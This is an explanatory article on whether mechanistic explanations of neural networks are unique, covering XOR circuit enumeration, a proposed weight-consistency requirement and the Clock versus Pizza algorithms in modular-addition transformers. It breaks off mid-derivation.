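# Requiring mechanistic explanations to be readable from a neural network's weights

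## Why can one network have several mechanistic explanations?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Researchers look for an algorithm that a person can follow, and for the parts of the network that run it. Chris Olah coined the name, which first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020 (Saphra and Wiegreffe, *Mechanistic?*, 2024). Researchers often compare the work to reverse engineering a compiled program to get back readable source code. But nobody writes an algorithm for a network before training it, as a programmer writes source code before compiling it, so it's an open question whether there is exactly one algorithm to recover. Even in very small networks, thousands of candidates can pass the usual tests.

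### Weights, activations and circuits

Training sets a network's *weights* (also called parameters), and from then on they are the same for every input. *Activations* are the intermediate values that the network computes on one particular input. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, each layer takes a list of numbers $h$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a fixed offset $b$, and passes each entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ (for example, one that turns negative numbers into zero):

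$$h' = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

Each entry of $h'$ is the activation of one neuron. The entry of $W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ in the old layer to neuron $i$ in the new one. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix and a single offset.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a more elaborate layout. They keep a running vector for each position in the text, the *residual stream*, a description that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention heads, which move information between positions, read from this vector and add their results to it, and so do MLP blocks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer as follows, leaving out offsets and normalization:

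$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds to the stream, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads' additions but before the MLP block's. Each component's input is the sum of the earlier components' outputs, so one can draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each component to every later one.

A *circuit* is a part of such a graph that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. The 2020 article *Zoom In* defined circuits in terms of features (directions in activation space) and the weights that connect them. More recent work tends to use a looser, operational definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. A subgraph can meet that definition even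 if no one has examined the weights on its arrows.

### Removing parts and swapping parts

The older way to check that a circuit does what researchers think it does is *ablation*, which means removing or scaling down part of the network and seeing whether the output changes. Removing a part can mean setting its activations to zero, to their average over many inputs, or to their values on another input, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked twelve neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons changed almost nothing. But giving the twelve neurons the values they take on other capital questions hardly changed the answers, because their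 activations were nearly the same on every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the rest of the network depended on, and Yavuz found no sign that it had removed information about any particular capital.

The other main method, the *interchange intervention*, is a more targeted version of that last step. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$, stores the result at location $L_1$, and then adds $z$. To test this, they run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at $L_1$. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite $L_1$ with the recorded values. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum of either input. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of such swaps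 on which the network and the proposed algorithm agree.

A failed swap doesn't refute the algorithm, because the researcher may have picked the wrong location. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a tiny network for logical AND. The network takes two inputs that are 0 or 1, computes $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. Suppose a researcher tests whether $h_1$ holds the first input and $h_2$ the second by running the network on (0, 1) and overwriting $h_1$ with its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the hypothesis were right, this would change the first input to 1 and the output to "true". The output stays "false", because 0.60 + 0.94 is only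 1.54. The swap fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each mix the two. If the researcher rotates $(h_1, h_2)$ back and does the swaps in the new coordinates, they all succeed.

### What counts as a rival explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) treat a mechanistic explanation as having two parts, what algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. They sort existing methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, then try to interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", they start from a candidate algorithm and search the activations for places that behave like its variables under interchange interventions.

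The idea of identifiability comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. *Non-identifiability* means that two or more incompatible explanations pass. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), non-identifiability persists even with infinitely many samples, whereas some of the instability that researchers see in circuits may be ordinary sampling noise.

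The simplest case is a network with two parallel pathways, A and B, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit containing only A passes as an explanation, and so does one containing only B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this example and adds that intervening on single components is enough to restore a unique explanation in this case. So the number of explanations that fit a network always depends on the tests used, and stricter tests can reduce it.

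Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in the part of the network where it runs. For example, two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons would be incompatible, but two that describe the same behaviour at different levels of detail would not.

### Counting every explanation of an XOR network

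Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to check exhaustively so that they could count the competing explanations. Their main example is an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

For the circuit-first strategy, they listed every possible circuit and ran each one with all other neurons and connections deleted. A circuit counted as perfect if it made no errors on XOR. They then interpreted each perfect circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, they recorded its activation for every combination of values of the neurons feeding it, tried every cut-off that splits those activations into 0s and 1s, and wrote down the resulting logic gate. If several gates fit, they followed up all of them. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations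 each, or 45,543 in total.

For the algorithm-first strategy, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and tried to map the intermediate steps of each onto every possible subset of neurons. A mapping was perfect if its IIA was 1. With four possible inputs, there are only sixteen base-and-source pairs to swap for each variable, so this check is exact. They kept only "minimal" mappings, presumably to stop near-duplicates from inflating the count. This left 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

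Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network of the same shape, in which one circuit has 24 interpretations. In the first twelve, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes NAND ("not both") and its neighbour computes NOR ("neither"). In the other twelve, the two neurons swap roles. Both readings fit because each neuron's activation is high when neither input is on, middling when one is on, and low when both are. The neuron is a NOR gate if the cut-off is above the middle value and a NAND gate if it is below, and nothing in the activations favours either cut-off.

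Other explanations in that list differ less. In the first interpretation, the output neuron negates one of the two neurons that feed it, while in the second it depends on both. The two interpretations differ only in what would happen if both of those neurons were at 0, which none of the four inputs produces. On the algorithm-first side, two of the four formulas that fit this network are the same formula with some intermediate values flipped from 0 to 1. So the 45,543 explanations are formally distinct, but the number of really different ideas about how the network works is much smaller. It is still more than one, since whether a neuron is a NAND gate or a NOR gate is a real difference.

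### Does the problem go away in bigger networks?

The number of explanations grows with network size, which suggests that XOR is not an unusual case. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation, and the circuit-first medians are undercounts because the search skipped the denser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

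Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that sparsity should decide, since it could mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for using one more neuron.

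They also tried a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST image dataset. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of 3, and an output. They separated the last layers from the rest, fed them the activations that real images produce, and counted 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be joined to any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 if the earlier layers have one. But the part whose circuits they counted is no bigger than the toy networks, so the result is weaker evidence about large networks than the 784 inputs might suggest.

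Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but researchers can test whether a particular circuit is unique by searching for another that does the same task. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence is the recipient of something, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, yet each scores 100% on the task with everything else set to zero. They also ran the model with only the connections outside each circuit, and accuracy fell to about 46%, even though the connections outside the first circuit include more than nine tenths of the second. Either the task depends heavily on the 96 shared connections, or the second circuit succeeds only when the rest of the network is set to zero. A circuit that can do the task by itself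 may therefore not be one that the intact model relies on.

Researchers also disagree about what differing circuits mean. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models (open language models, in this case with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). The circuits looked different, but connections specific to one set of inputs also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits all perform the same computation. Méloux and colleagues would still count them as incompatible explanations, because their locations differ. Treating the circuits as one explanation seems fine for someone who wants only the algorithm, but someone who wants to know which parts of the model to edit or monitor also needs the location.

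### A test that the enumeration left out

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, from accepting any explanation that is useful for prediction and control to demanding that researchers justify every component they leave out. Another option is to require that an explanation be readable from the network's weights. The tests that Méloux and colleagues enumerate all concern activations and outputs. Circuit error compares outputs, the search for logic gates sorts activations, and IIA compares outputs after swapping activations. The weights are used only to compute these values. Interest in reading the weights themselves goes back to the start of the field. The founding posts of 2020 set out to understand neurons "in terms of their weights", as Saphra and Wiegreffe quote them, and a later article in the same series, *Visualizing Weights* (2021), likened the weights to the assembly instructions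 of a compiled program and called them the fundamental thing to understand.

An explanation usually implies something about the weights, even if its author never states it. If the output neuron of the XOR network negates one neuron and ignores the other, the connection from the ignored neuron should be too weak to matter, and anyone with the network can look up its strength. In the AND network, looking at the weight matrix would have revealed the 20-degree rotation before anyone tried a swap. The extra requirement is *weight consistency*, which means that whatever an explanation implies about the weights must be true of the actual weights. This might not cut 45,543 explanations down to one, but it would at least give researchers grounds for rejecting some that pass the other tests.

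## What does it mean to read an explanation from the weights?

Weight consistency can be written as a statement about sets. Suppose a network has $n$ parameters, and write their trained values as one long list $\theta^*$, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Let $\Theta_E$ be the set of all points at which everything that an explanation $E$ implies about the weights is true. The explanation is consistent with the weights if

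$$\theta^* \in \Theta_E$$

or, since training rarely produces round numbers, if $\theta^*$ lies close enough to $\Theta_E$. Two very small networks show how this works.

### Two networks that compute XOR

Both networks have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Network A is a common teaching example, which Kang works through in a set of lecture slides:

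$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Network B has the same layout but different weights:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

| Inputs | A: $h_1$ | A: $h_2$ | A: output | B: hidden neurons | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
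| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs on all four input pairs, so testing them on those pairs can't tell them apart. But in A, each hidden neuron gives the two inputs equal weights, so the output depends only on their sum. In B, the two weights have opposite signs, and the output is the absolute difference between the inputs.

Hidden neuron $j$ has weights $a_j$ and $b_j$ on the network's two inputs. The explanation "the network works from the sum of its inputs" is compatible only with parameter vectors where $a_j = b_j$ for every $j$, and "the network works from the difference" only with those where $b_j = -a_j$. A is in the "sum" set and B is in the "difference" set. A isn't near the "difference" set, because the closest point in that set has all four input weights equal to zero, and a network with those weights outputs 0 for every input.

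With real trained weights, someone has to decide how close to $\Theta_E$ is close enough. Raw distance is a poor guide, since a small change to one weight can affect the output more than a large change to another. It might be better to move the weights to the nearest point in $\Theta_E$ and measure how much the output changes.

Hidden activations and outputs also distinguish these two networks. The activations differ when both inputs are on, and the outputs differ on non-binary inputs. For example, at (0.5, 0.5), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. The advantage of looking at the weights is that a reader can find the difference without having to think of testing an input like (0.5, 0.5).

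### Three strengths of the requirement

A researcher who wants an explanation "from the weights" could be asking for consistency, derivability or sufficiency.

*Consistency* is the weakest of these. It requires only that an explanation fit the weights, whether the researcher arrived at it by ablation, by looking at activations or by guessing. It rules out "A works from the difference", along with any explanation that needs a connection the network doesn't have. But it doesn't rule out vague explanations. "The network uses both inputs" permits almost every parameter vector, so it is consistent with A, B and nearly any other network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) borrows criteria from the philosophy of science for choosing between explanations. One of them is precision, which is higher when an explanation's predictions concentrate on a small part of what researchers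 could have observed. Applied to weights, this means that passing the consistency check is better evidence for an explanation when $\Theta_E$ is small.

*Derivability* means that someone who has the weights can work out the explanation without running the network. For A, let $s = x_1 + x_2$. When $s$ is between 0 and 1, $h_1 = s$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the output is $s$. When $s$ is above 1, the output is $s - 2(s - 1) = 2 - s$. The output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 at $s = 2$, which is XOR if the inputs are binary. Derivability would rule out an explanation supported only by a pattern in recorded activations, such as a label given to a neuron after looking at the inputs that made it fire. It would do so even if the label were correct and consistent with the weights, because nobody has derived the label from them.

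A derivation also has to account for the nonlinearity. Multiplying B's weights through while ignoring its ReLUs gives $(x_1 - x_2) + (x_2 - x_1) = 0$, as if B's output didn't depend on its inputs. *Visualizing Weights* reports the same problem in the image classifier InceptionV1, where some neurons detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture. Neurons two layers earlier excite these boundary detectors in some contexts and inhibit them in others, and multiplying the weights through cancels the two effects.

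*Sufficiency* means that the parts named in the explanation are enough to rebuild the behaviour. If $\Theta_{\text{XOR}}$ is the set of all parameter vectors that compute XOR, the condition is

$$\Theta_E \subseteq \Theta_{\text{XOR}}$$

so that any network fitting the description computes XOR. "A works from the sum" is consistent and derivable, but it isn't sufficient, because a network that adds its inputs and doubles the result fits it too. It becomes sufficient if one adds that $h_1$ passes on the sum, $h_2$ passes on whatever exceeds 1, and the output subtracts $h_2$ twice. Sufficiency therefore rules out explanations that are true but leave out something essential.

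Without consistency, sufficiency would admit wrong explanations. For example, B's formula rebuilds XOR perfectly but is wrong as an account of A. Sufficiency also doesn't imply derivability, since a researcher could find all the necessary parts by experiment and then show that they rebuild the behaviour. In larger networks, rebuilding the behaviour takes a lot of work, and some researchers try to replace this step with a mathematical proof.

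### Does the first neuron count, or does it compute OR?

Even in A, the weights don't determine a single description of $h_1$. Its value is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are, so the obvious reading is that it counts the inputs that are on. It could also be called an OR gate, because $h_2$ behaves like an AND gate and a standard way to write XOR is "OR but not AND". "Count" matches the value of $h_1$ exactly on all four inputs, while "OR" matches only after one picks a cut-off between 0 and 1 and treats everything above it as "true".

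Méloux and colleagues allow this kind of cut-off. In their definition, a mapping $\tau$ translates activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. The mapping is consistent if it makes no difference whether one first runs the network's step and then translates, or first translates and then runs the algorithm's step. With the cut-off in place, this holds for OR:

$$\tau(h_1) = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$$

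It also holds for "count", if the variable can take three values. But Méloux and colleagues restricted their algorithms to variables with two values, so a search like theirs would find OR in this network but could not find counting.

The output weights give some reason to prefer "count". The weight on $h_2$ is −2 because $h_1$ is 2 when both inputs are on, and $h_2$, which is then 1, has to cancel it. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ were ordinary gates that output 0 or 1, XOR would be $h_1 - h_2$, and the weight would be −1. Swapping activations also supports "count". When A runs on (0, 1) but $h_1$ is overwritten with its value from (1, 1), the output goes from 1 to 2, as the counting explanation predicts. If $h_1$ were an OR gate, the output should not change, since OR is true for both inputs.

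Someone who prefers OR can reply that the output needs a cut-off as well. If every output above 0.5 counts as "true", then OR passes this swap and all the others. Each explanation permits a set of weights. OR with cut-offs permits any weights that make $h_1$ clearly higher when an input is on than when neither is, while "count" permits only weights where both input weights are 1 and the offset is zero. A is in both sets, so both explanations meet the consistency requirement. Preferring the smaller set would favour "count", but the requirement doesn't include that preference.

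The two explanations also may not be rivals. Ignoring the difference between 1 and 2 turns the count into OR, so OR may just be a less detailed description of the same thing. A disagreement over whether a neuron is a NAND gate or a NOR gate can't be settled this way, because neither gate is a simplified version of the other.

### Curve detectors and compiled programs

The main example in the Circuits thread, the founding posts of 2020, was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four concern the images that make the neurons fire, and the other three concern the neurons' connections.

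The argument about implementation starts from the weights between an earlier, cruder curve detector and a later one, which form a 5×5 grid with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the large positive weights trace out a curve, and small negative or zero weights surround them. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron, and the whole pattern rotates as the preferred angle changes. Another argument is that later neurons which use the curve detectors, such as circle detectors, use them in a way that makes sense for curves. For the last argument, the researchers built their own curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, and reported that these "significantly mimic" the originals.

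The hand-built version nearly tests sufficiency, although mimicking a neuron is a looser standard than reproducing it. The argument from implementation falls between consistency and derivability because it uses the actual weights, but the researchers already knew from images what the earlier neurons responded to, and they left many smaller weights unexplained. *Zoom In* also proposes a test beyond inspection, in which a researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights.

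In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah explains why one would want to read weights. He extends the comparison with a compiled program: the architecture corresponds to the machine that runs the program, and the activations correspond to the contents of memory. Nobody can understand a large program by trying every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Programmers can understand it because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though a very long one.

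But the analogy also shows why weights alone are often not enough. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means little unless the reader knows what x and y stand for. Similarly, Olah argues, understanding a parameter requires understanding the activations it connects. This is easy in A, since every weight is at most one step from an input or the output, whose meanings are known. Olah notes that something similar is possible in transformers that have attention but no MLP layers. In most networks, researchers first have to find out what the hidden activations represent. *Visualizing Weights* does this with pictures of what each neuron responds to, which it likens to automatic variable names. So the Circuits researchers used activations to name the parts of hidden layers and weights to see how those parts fit together, and never derived their explanations of these layers strictly from the weights.

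### How "mechanistic" came to mean less

Some definitions still start from the weights. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes the field as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms". Other definitions make the weights optional, such as one from a 2024 workshop, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, in which researchers "often" examine weights and activations.

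Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four current uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only work that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, and a looser one covers any description of a model's internals, including its activations or weights. The other two are cultural. One covers whatever a particular research community produces, and the other covers all research on interpreting AI. None of the four requires researchers to examine the weights. Even under the strictest, they can test a causal claim by changing activations.

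A more recent attempt to tighten the definition leaves this gap open. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires a valid explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, give a step-by-step causal account and make predictions that could turn out false. It counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts, and not just the outputs, match the model's own at every layer over some distribution of data. This standard has no separate condition on the weights, and how faithful an explanation is can depend on which data one chooses.

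### Can a reading of the weights also use the data?

Suppose that network A never receives the input (1, 1). Then $h_2$ is always 0, and an explanation that omits it and gives the output as just $h_1$ matches every activation that matters on the other three inputs. If the explanation adds that $h_2$ is always off, it predicts that neuron correctly too. But the weight of −2 is still there, and anyone who reads it can tell that the network would output 0 on (1, 1). Whether $h_2$ belongs in the explanation depends on whether the explanation should cover only the network's usual inputs or any input.

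Trained language models have the same problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines the direct effect of each token (a word or piece of a word) on a one-layer transformer's prediction of the next token. Ranked by weight size, the top connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers instead ranked connections by their average effect on the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens of training text. Sensible continuations then came first, and the effect of the "utions" connection was only about a thousandth of theirs.

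Requiring a reading of the weights to hold for every possible input and use no data would be too strict even for A, which computes XOR only on the assumption that its inputs are 0 or 1. Without that assumption, we can say only that the output rises and then falls as their sum increases. The requirement would still appeal to anyone worried about what a model will do in unfamiliar situations.

Studying only realistic inputs instead of the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Olah writes that he was once quite invested in that approach, but he now objects that even the set of natural images has far too many dimensions to explore, since any object could enter any picture from any side.

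A reasonable compromise is to let a reading use facts about the data if it states them as premises. The explanation of A is still derivable because, given the premise that the inputs are 0 or 1, the rest follows from the weights by arithmetic. The ranking over 537 million tokens is different because nobody can produce it without running the model. An explanation built on that ranking can still be consistent with the weights, but its choice of which weights matter might not hold for a different body of text.

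## What do the weights of a modular-addition network show?

Modular addition, written $a + b \bmod p$, gives the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 11 + 5 is 4. Networks that learn this are much bigger than the XOR networks, but they have only $p^2$ possible inputs, so researchers can run them on every input and compare the results with the weights. Since 2023 researchers have broadly agreed that small transformers solve the task using waves. They still disagree about how the networks combine those waves, and the evidence from the weights is weakest at that step.

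### Waves in the embedding

The network starts by looking up each input number in its *embedding matrix* $W_E$, which has one column of weights for each number from 0 to $p - 1$. A row of this matrix is therefore a list of $p$ weights, one per number. The *discrete Fourier transform* rewrites such a list as a constant plus a sum of waves. For odd $p$:

$$W_E[r, a] = m_r + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} \big( \alpha_{r,k} \cos(w_k a) + \beta_{r,k} \sin(w_k a) \big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

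The wave with frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles as $a$ goes from 0 to $p$. With $p = 113$, the rewriting turns 113 weights into one constant and 56 pairs of coefficients without losing any information. A random list of weights needs all 56 frequencies. If the rows of a trained matrix need only a few, training must have produced that pattern, and anyone with the weights can find it without running the network.

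Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer with $p = 113$, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the pairs to study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Only 6 of the 56 frequencies were sizeable in the embedding. Later parts of the network made significant use of just five of these, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so reading the embedding alone would have given one frequency too many. In four more training runs, the network ended up using three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run.

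A single frequency is enough to place the numbers on a circle. The pair $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ is the point at angle $w_k a$, and each step from $a$ to $a + 1$ rotates it by $w_k$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums that differ by a multiple of the modulus land on the same point.

### From waves to an answer

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues proposed adds the angles with school trigonometry. The network multiplies waves in $a$ by waves in $b$ and combines the products. Writing $\theta_a = w_k a$ for the angle of $a$, and likewise for the other numbers:

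$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score, or *logit*, by adding up one wave per frequency. Each wave is the first result times $\cos\theta_c$ plus the second times $\sin\theta_c$, which equals $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and is largest when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would leave little margin for error. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998 of the top score, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the waves for several frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

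The last step is the easiest to check against the weights. The MLP's output matrix and the final matrix that produces the logits have no nonlinearity between them, so their product, $W_L$, gives each neuron's direct effect on each of the 113 logits. If the algorithm is right, $W_L$ should contain only the waves $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ for the five frequencies. Those ten waves reproduce $W_L$ with an error below 0.55% of its size. This check leaves out the route by which information bypasses the MLP. Nanda and colleagues justified the omission by running the network without that route, which left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss (a measure of error) from $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to $9.1 \cdot 10^{-7}$.

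The weights show which ten combinations of neurons the network uses. They don't directly show what values these combinations take, because the neurons apply a ReLU, so the researchers ran the network on all pairs of inputs to find out. For example, in the combination that multiplies $\cos(w_{14}c)$, the product of the cosines of the two angles had a coefficient of 44.6 and the product of their sines had a coefficient of −43.6. All other terms were smaller. The algorithm needs these two coefficients to be opposite in sign and equal in size, and their sizes are nearly equal.

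The table separates the evidence by what a researcher needs in order to obtain it.

| What they examined | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of the embedding | 6 of 56 frequencies have real size | Weights |
| Fourier transform of $W_L$ | Ten waves, error under 0.55% | Weights |
| Score each attention head gives each number | One frequency per head, explaining 92–99% of the variance | Weights |
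| Values of the ten combinations of neurons | The expected sum terms explain 93–98% of the variance | Weights and activations |
| Individual neurons | For 433 of 512, one frequency explains over 85% of the variance | Activations |
| Logits | Five terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explain 95% of the variance | Outputs |
| Logits with all but the key frequencies removed | Loss falls by 70% | Ablation |
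| Neuron activations with the ten directions removed | Loss rises to 5.27, worse than guessing | Ablation |

The weights support the beginning and end of the algorithm well, but the multiplication in the middle less well. An attention head can multiply because it scales what it copies by an attention weight that depends on the input. In two of the four heads, the attention weights and the copied information had the same frequency, 35 in one head and 52 in the other, so their product gives the terms the algorithm needs. The other two heads had attention patterns that added up to a constant, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that these heads only amplify the embedding. No head therefore multiplies frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the MLP must produce their product terms. The account of how it does so rested on fitting curves to its activations.

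Later summaries tend to omit this detail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, still gives trigonometric identities as the algorithm researchers recovered from these networks.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and described a rival, the Pizza, that needs no multiplication. The Pizza averages the two embeddings. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$ on a circle of frequency $k$, their midpoint is

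$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big) \cdot \big(\cos(w_k(a+b)/2),\ \sin(w_k(a+b)/2)\big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the sum. Midpoints on opposite sides of the centre have angles half a turn apart, and doubling makes that a full turn, so they give the same sum. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, and it can compute each absolute value with two ReLUs, because $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$.

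The two algorithms give each answer $c$ these logits:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \big|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The pairs (2, 2), (1, 3) and (11, 5) all add up to 4:

| Pair | Difference $a - b$ | Pizza factor | Clock logits for 4 and 5 | Pizza logits for 4 and 5 |
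|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1, 0.87 | 1, 0.87 |
| (1, 3) | −2 | 0.87 | 1, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.75 |
| (11, 5) | 6 | 0 | 1, 0.87 | 0, 0 |

The Clock works the same way on all three pairs, but the Pizza can't add the last pair because 11 and 5 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. If $p$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

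Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle, so the Fourier transform of the embedding can't show which one a network uses, though it can rule out both. Zhong and colleagues found that, among their transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of the one-layer ones and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The researchers left the question of what those networks compute for later work.

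### Telling them apart by gradients and outputs

To decide which algorithm a network uses, Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained with $p = 59$. Model A had constant attention, meaning its heads gave every position the same weight and so couldn't multiply. Model B had ordinary, learned attention.

Their first measure, *gradient symmetricity*, asks whether a small change to $E_a$ affects a logit in the same way as the same change to $E_b$. It is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over sampled inputs and answers:

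$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \text{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a}, \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so it should score 100%. Differentiating the Clock formula gives a similarity of $\cos(w_k(a-b))$ for each pair, which averages to zero over all pairs, so a pure Clock should score about zero. Model A scored 99.37%. Model B scored 33.36%, which is far too low for a Pizza but too high for a pure Clock.

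The second measure, *distance irrelevance*, is the average spread of the correct answers' logits among input pairs with the same difference $a - b$, divided by their spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the logit depends almost entirely on the difference, as in the Pizza algorithm. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard values up to about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza.

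*The Clock and the Pizza* also used circle isolation, which changes the embedding matrix so that only one circle remains, and checked which formula matched the logits. In Model A, the Pizza formula explained between 99.18% and 99.28% of the variance in the logits for each of three circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. With one circle left, Model A's overall accuracy was 32.8%, and its accuracy was zero at particular values of $a - b$, as the Pizza predicts.

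A score of 75% for the wrong formula may seem high, but the two formulas resemble each other. Treat the angles as evenly spread and write $C$ for the Clock logit and $P$ for the Pizza logit. The average of $|\cos|$ over a full turn is $2/\pi$ and the average of $\cos^2$ is $1/2$, so the squared correlation between them is

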